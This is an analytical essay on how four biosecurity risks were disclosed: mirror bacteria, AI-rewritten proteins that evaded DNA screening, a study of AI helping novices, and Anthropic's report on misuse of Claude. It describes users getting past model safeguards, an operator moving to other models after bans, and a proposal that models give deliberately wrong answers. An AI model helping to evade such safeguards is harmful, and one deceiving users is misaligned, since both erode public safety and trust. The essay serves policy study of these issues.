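Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from the right-handed form and its proteins from the left-handed one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein and colleagues think scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years (*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, 2026). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

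The idea of mirror organisms was public long before anyone properly investigated the danger. After a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that normal life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*), but few people took this up. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites. John Glass, a biologist who attended, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there.

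Accounts differ on who first took the danger seriously. The New York Times (2024) reported that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took his concern to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Ornes, someone in the funder's biosecurity group had already suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the funder began paying for Esvelt's research on biosecurity. Both accounts can be true if the funder raised the question and Esvelt came back with an alarming answer. In that case, the same organisation also paid for the first answer and then brought together the scientists who checked it.

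Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, over dinner in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could dismiss it. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included the Nobel prize-winning chemist Jack Szostak and Kate Adamala, a biologist who shared a grant to work towards mirror cells. Another member, Vaughn Cooper, told The New York Times that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

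The group seems to have stayed quiet mainly because it was still checking whether it was right, but it also wanted to prepare the people a public warning would affect. In the second half of 2024, its members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. According to *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass also briefed a meeting a few weeks before publication whose participants had to keep what they heard confidential.

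In all, 34 months passed between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and publication, and for part of that time scientists kept working towards mirror cells without knowing about the danger. A University of Minnesota biologist writes in a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (2025) that "there was no mechanism in place to caution us" about dangers outside the team's own field. Outside the private group, five scientists and ethicists had been meeting roughly every quarter since about 2020 to discuss the ethics of working with the building blocks of mirror life (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five later signed the public warning.

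### Why the scientists published

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. It argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Its 38 authors wanted funders to refuse such work and nobody to make a complete set of mirror genes or proteins from which someone could assemble a cell. They did not want new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

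The technical report concedes that publication would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and that this is not always the best way to reduce a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria, and nobody could ask them to stop without telling them why. Several funders were already supporting early steps, and without a warning researchers might even have made the most dangerous changes for harmless reasons.

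The other reason concerns misuse. The report estimates that making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. A malicious group could not manage this alone, but it might not have to if respectable laboratories unknowingly did most of the work. A warning would therefore give attackers little they could use soon, and it would discourage the people whose work they would need. It was also better to start the discussion while the technical obstacles were still large.

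To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose that if the scientists say nothing, well-meaning researchers have a 30 per cent chance of building a mirror bacterium within 30 years and someone malicious has a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.99, or about 31 per cent. If a warning cuts the first chance to 5 per cent but triples the second to 3 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 8 per cent.

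This treats the two outcomes as equally bad, although a careful laboratory might keep its bacterium contained. If only one in ten bacteria built by well-meaning researchers escaped, the chance of a release would be nearly the same either way, about 4.0 per cent with silence and 3.5 per cent with a warning. The case for publishing would then depend more on the report's second reason, which is that once a respectable laboratory has worked out how to make a mirror bacterium, others can repeat the work without its precautions.

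Adamala and colleagues withheld little. Their article even outlines more than one way someone might eventually build a mirror bacterium, though each depends on methods that do not yet exist. They relied on the difficulty of the work for protection, whereas the researchers who found botulinum toxin H had relied on withholding a sequence. Nobody could aim a mirror bacterium or recall it after release, so it would also have little appeal for most attackers, such as al-Qaeda, which wanted to kill its enemies and survive them.

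### What followed the warning

The response was unusually quick. Adamala and several colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general published a brief on the risks. According to Think Global Health, a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris was to be the first in a series of public meetings, followed by others in Manchester and Singapore. A policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, included members from Chinese, African and Western institutions.

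By February 2026 the signatories did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the warning worked, because nobody could have succeeded by then. The warning will be better tested when a single laboratory could make the bacteria and some government or company sees a use for them. The signatories would also have difficulty detecting a secret programme.

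Disclosing the risk from mirror bacteria also gave people outside biosecurity a worst case they could read about and dispute. They had often heard that the worst dangers were too hazardous to describe, as David Thorstad did when he asked what exactly the risk was. Officials can use the mirror bacteria example to debate monitoring or controls on materials without anyone revealing a more immediate threat. The example is only a partial substitute for describing such a threat, since a measure that would stop a mirror bacterium may do nothing about an ordinary virus.

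### Doubts about the warning

Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington, a biologist in Texas, puts mirror life at about "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity, but also wants more study of it. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, suggests that the subject gets so much attention because it sounds cool.

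The main practical dispute is about where research should stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks they are worth developing because they could make drugs more efficiently. In slides prepared for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Evans and colleagues complain that the *Science* statement did not specify which preliminary technologies should be allowed. That is a little unfair, since the statement defended research on individual molecules and named two things that nobody should make. But it did not settle most of the cases in between, including ribosomes.

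Others have doubts about how a few dozen scientists came to frame the question. In October 2025, more than 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and congressional staff attended a workshop on mirror life, a third of them in person. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) drew lessons from the workshop, including the need to avoid elitism and involve the public early. They observed that debates over experiments with dangerous viruses had shown "the perils of secrecy and delayed engagement". They did not accuse the 2024 group by name, but the description fits that group, which met privately for more than a year before publishing its warning and recommendations together.

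The workshop's polls show how far the private group's conclusions were from being common ground. Participants gave these answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | Extremely 16%, very 18%, moderately 27%, slightly 3%, don't know 36% |
| Should research aimed at creating it be prohibited at this stage? | Yes 27%, no 31%, unsure 42% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | Yes 80%, no 6%, unsure 14% |

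Ten months after the 38 authors recommended a prohibition, only about a quarter of these participants supported one. Many of the participants had presumably spent less time on the subject than the authors. Most had a professional interest in research or its regulation, so they do not represent the public, but they included people who would have to enforce a ban.

Gillum and colleagues suggest "evidence gates", scientific milestones at which a project would have to pause for review. They also argue that rules will fail if people see them as imposed by experts who ignored wider values. Adamala and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism by calling their recommendations a starting point and inviting the public to respond. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert who took no part in the project, called the group's decision to publish and ask for discussion "a role model of responsible science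 today". The criticism therefore applies more to the period before December 2024 than to the period after it.

Independent discussion has been hard to arrange even since then. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the signatories helped to found, co-sponsored the workshop. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, which had also paid for Esvelt's early research. Participants still disagreed with the signatories, but a public body would be a better host for a debate about whether the original funder was right.

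### The Paraphrase Project

The second danger already existed when researchers found it, and it could be fixed. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software often failed to recognise it. They did this entirely on computers. Some, but not all, of the rewritten proteins would probably still have worked.

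At first only Microsoft staff and a few others knew of the flaw. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described it in an internal technical report dated 27 October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A small group at the workshop recognised the problem. Microsoft then brought in DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and worked with them in confidence for ten months. Four DNA companies helped test and repair the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work.

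The team kept its findings confidential because DNA companies were relying on software that an attacker might have been able to evade. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team copied the way computer security specialists treat a "zero-day", a flaw for which no repair exists yet. The team published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, once companies had widely adopted the repairs. This was just over 23 months after the technical report, nearly eight times the 90 days that software companies have usually had to repair a flaw before it is made public. The confidential work with partners took only ten of those months, and some of the rest presumably went into peer review and a long argument over what to publish.

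That argument involved government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. They settled on publishing the paper and keeping the sensitive data and computer code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself.

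Applicants for access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the tier and includes a promise not to pass the material on. The scheme allows for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity.

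This arrangement is close to what the US government's advisers wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2011, when no agency was willing to set it up. Here the researchers' own employer designed and paid for the arrangement before publication, so *Science* did not have to wait for a government to act. That may have been the main difference between the two cases. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

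### How well the access scheme protects the material

Microsoft describes how the scheme should work but gives no figures for requests, approvals or refusals. Anyone judging the scheme would want to know these figures, how long applicants wait, whether the committee ever rejects someone from a respected institution, and whether anyone it approved has found a mistake in the work. An approval rate near 100 per cent could mean only suitable people apply or the committee checks very little.

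Because the scheme is permanent, even a small risk of leaks adds up. Suppose the committee approves 20 researchers, none of them hostile, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing or leaking the material. The chance of a leak is about 10 per cent within five years and about 33 per cent within 20. The scheme therefore needs to release or destroy material that nobody needs any more. The harm a leak could do would shrink over time if DNA companies kept improving their software.

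Software patches protect only the companies that install them. Microsoft says that companies have adopted the patches globally and that the patches make screening significantly more resistant to AI-designed sequences, but it does not guarantee that screening will catch them all. Some companies do not screen orders at all, and publication revealed that unpatched software had a weakness. Microsoft could accept the risk because the companies it had reached were better protected than before, and secrecy would not have persuaded the others to start screening.

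Regulation would help more. In the United States, checks on DNA orders have moved from a voluntary practice towards a legal requirement, with support from both parties and the industry (Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Hopkins thinks foreign companies might also adopt the checks to keep selling to American customers, although gridlock in Congress could delay this. A published flaw that companies had already repaired gave supporters of regulation a concrete example to cite.

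The participants were mostly the people with the most to lose from a mistake, which is a strength in finding a repair but a weakness in deciding what others may see. Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's 12 authors, had also co-written the advice to newcomers on discussing biological hazards. Microsoft designed the scheme that it claims is a model for other fields. A sceptic who wanted to test the repairs independently would have to apply to the scheme's own committee, and the agreement not to pass material on could limit what they published afterwards.

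### The study of novices

The third case concerns the general ability of AI systems to help people with biology, which is a harder problem to repair. In 2026, a study of beginners and a company's report on its own users described different parts of this problem.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, working mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* in February 2026. They gave 57 people with little or no biological training difficult questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. For each task, participants either could use several leading AI models of 2025 or had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, switching between the two conditions. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one computing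 task.

AI raised the participants' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's summary says "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had experts' scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them.

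The study also reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers counted participants who gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because people may not mention every refusal. All the work took place on computers, so a high score does not show that a beginner could do the same thing in a laboratory. Specialists on tacit knowledge disagree about whether a beginner could.

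Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is an attention hazard, because it tells people with little training that AI could make up for that. They published because hiding the evidence would leave governments and AI companies unaware of a fast-changing risk. They reported combined scores and left out anything that would work as instructions. They had less reason to wait than Microsoft, because no single fix would have made publication safe.

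The added danger was probably small, because AI companies had already announced that their models gave beginners some help, and anyone curious could ask a chatbot. Defenders gained more, because the earlier trials had often tested a single model on eight to ten people. It is harder to say whether the paper should have included its suggestion that plausible but wrong answers may deter a determined user better than a refusal does. If companies adopted this policy, users who had read the paper could learn to check for false answers. The policy therefore fails Kant's test, since publicising it would help to defeat it. Honest researchers might also act on the false information.

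### Anthropic's five cases

The evidence in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came from real users. The company published it on 10 September 2026, about four months after it had investigated or banned most of the accounts involved. The biology section describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for work that might also support a weapons programme:

- A grant application for research at a military institute that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Claude's safeguards blocked it.
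- Several weeks of planning for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards confined the researcher to weaker models, which gave limited help.
- A grant application for work on relatives of the smallpox virus, which a leading model drafted in about an hour.
- A collection of animal venoms, with software to redesign them, which the researcher intended for painkillers and other drugs.
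- The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme. The researcher asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The safeguards mostly allowed the last three. Anthropic says it designed the safeguards to stop beginners from reproducing known weapons, and that no filter can reliably tell an expert's good intentions from bad ones.

When Anthropic finished investigating the first case in May, it banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. Keeping the investigation secret until then made sense because a public report could have warned the people the company was trying to remove. The operator was back within days of the bans, and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Banning an account at one company therefore may not stop the work, which is one reason to tell competitors and the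 public.

Anthropic said it also published because it knew of no other company that had publicly shared evidence of this kind, and because AI companies now see things that governments do not. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, 2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before its release. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and naming them could have put them in danger. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, although its report names the virus or family of viruses in the first three cases.

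### What outsiders could conclude

Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His description goes well beyond the report, which presents them as evidence of dual-use research, not of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, the biodefence scholar who had criticised the argument for horsepox vaccine, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it would be a leap to infer a secret weapons programme. The diseases are public health problems where they occur, and armies study them to protect their troops.

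The scientists' efforts to hide are also weaker evidence of dangerous intent than they seem. Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, so even a researcher with peaceful aims would have to hide their location to use it. If nearly everyone in a group hides, hiding does not help distinguish the dangerous members from the rest. The request to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports is more suspicious because it kept information from the programme's own readers, but a scientist might also do that to protect an unpublished result.

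To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence about the country. Anthropic withheld most of this information. The redactions protect scientists who may be innocent, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether those scientists are innocent. Governments that received the details can investigate, but the public has to choose between Weber's reading and Koblentz's without that information.

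Anthropic chose these cases as notable examples, so their number does not show how common the problem is. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest were worrying.

Anthropic also had an interest in how readers understood the report. The company concluded that companies should offer their most capable biological tools only to vetted users, which it was already starting to do. The report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct, according to WDBO. The timing proves nothing about the evidence, and a company worried only about its reputation might have kept quiet about the requests its safeguards let through. But the public learned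 about these cases only because Anthropic chose to report them. Tom Inglesby, who had argued against publishing the horsepox method, praised the disclosure and noted that no US policy requires companies to test their models for such dangers.

The study and the company's report leave out different things for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI helped people who were not real attackers, and they omitted details that might have helped an attacker. Anthropic could only estimate how much Claude had helped its real users, and it mostly omitted names. Neither document shows that AI has brought anyone closer to a working weapon. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the US government to review new models itself. Such reviews would not depend on what companies choose to reveal.

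### What made disclosure easier

The four publications differ in how soon the danger could arrive, whether anyone could remove it, and how easily the discoverers could find the people who needed to know.

| Publication | Time before publishing | How close the danger was | Repair | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about mirror bacteria | 34 months from Esvelt's talk with Relman | At least a decade away | None after a release, but scientists can decide not to build them | Funders and a few laboratories |
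| Paraphrase Project | 23 months from the technical report | Present | Better software | Companies that make DNA |
| Study of novices | Less than a year from the end of testing | Present, but uncertain outside computers | Partial | AI companies and governments |
| Anthropic's five cases | About four months from most investigations | Present, but intentions unknown | Partial | AI companies and governments |

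The warning about mirror bacteria was safer to publish because the bacteria were still years away, and attackers could not use the information in the meantime. The delay also gave the scientists time to look for errors and brief governments. But people easily dismiss a distant danger, and the obstacles to making mirror bacteria will shrink. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise those who explain the danger to anticipate objections and misperceptions. These will probably multiply if years pass and nothing happens.

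Of the three groups, Microsoft benefited most from having a repair available, because it gave the team a clear point at which to publish. The scientists worried about mirror bacteria had no such point. Their main defence was the warning itself, which worked by changing what other scientists chose to do, so each month of silence delayed that protection. Anthropic could ban accounts and strengthen its own safeguards, but it could not strengthen the safeguards of models that people have already downloaded.

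Three of the four had a known list of defenders, so they could tell some people in confidence first. Microsoft's list was the most useful, because fairly few companies could install the repair. None of the lists was complete. Some DNA companies do not check orders, and a laboratory that had never published on mirror biology would not have been on anyone's list. Publication reached people whom private briefings had missed.

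It also helped that all four could describe the danger without explaining how to cause it. The method for making mirror bacteria does not exist yet, Microsoft could restrict access to its code, and readers could understand a test score or an account of misuse without instructions for causing harm. For some findings, describing the danger would nearly give away the method, for example if one short sentence were enough to tell a skilled biologist what to try.

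These cases are public because the people involved decided that disclosure was safe enough, so the cases probably make such decisions look easier than they usually are. Someone who discovered an imminent danger that had no fix and could not be described without revealing hazardous details would have good reason to say nothing, and outsiders could not judge whether that silence was wise.
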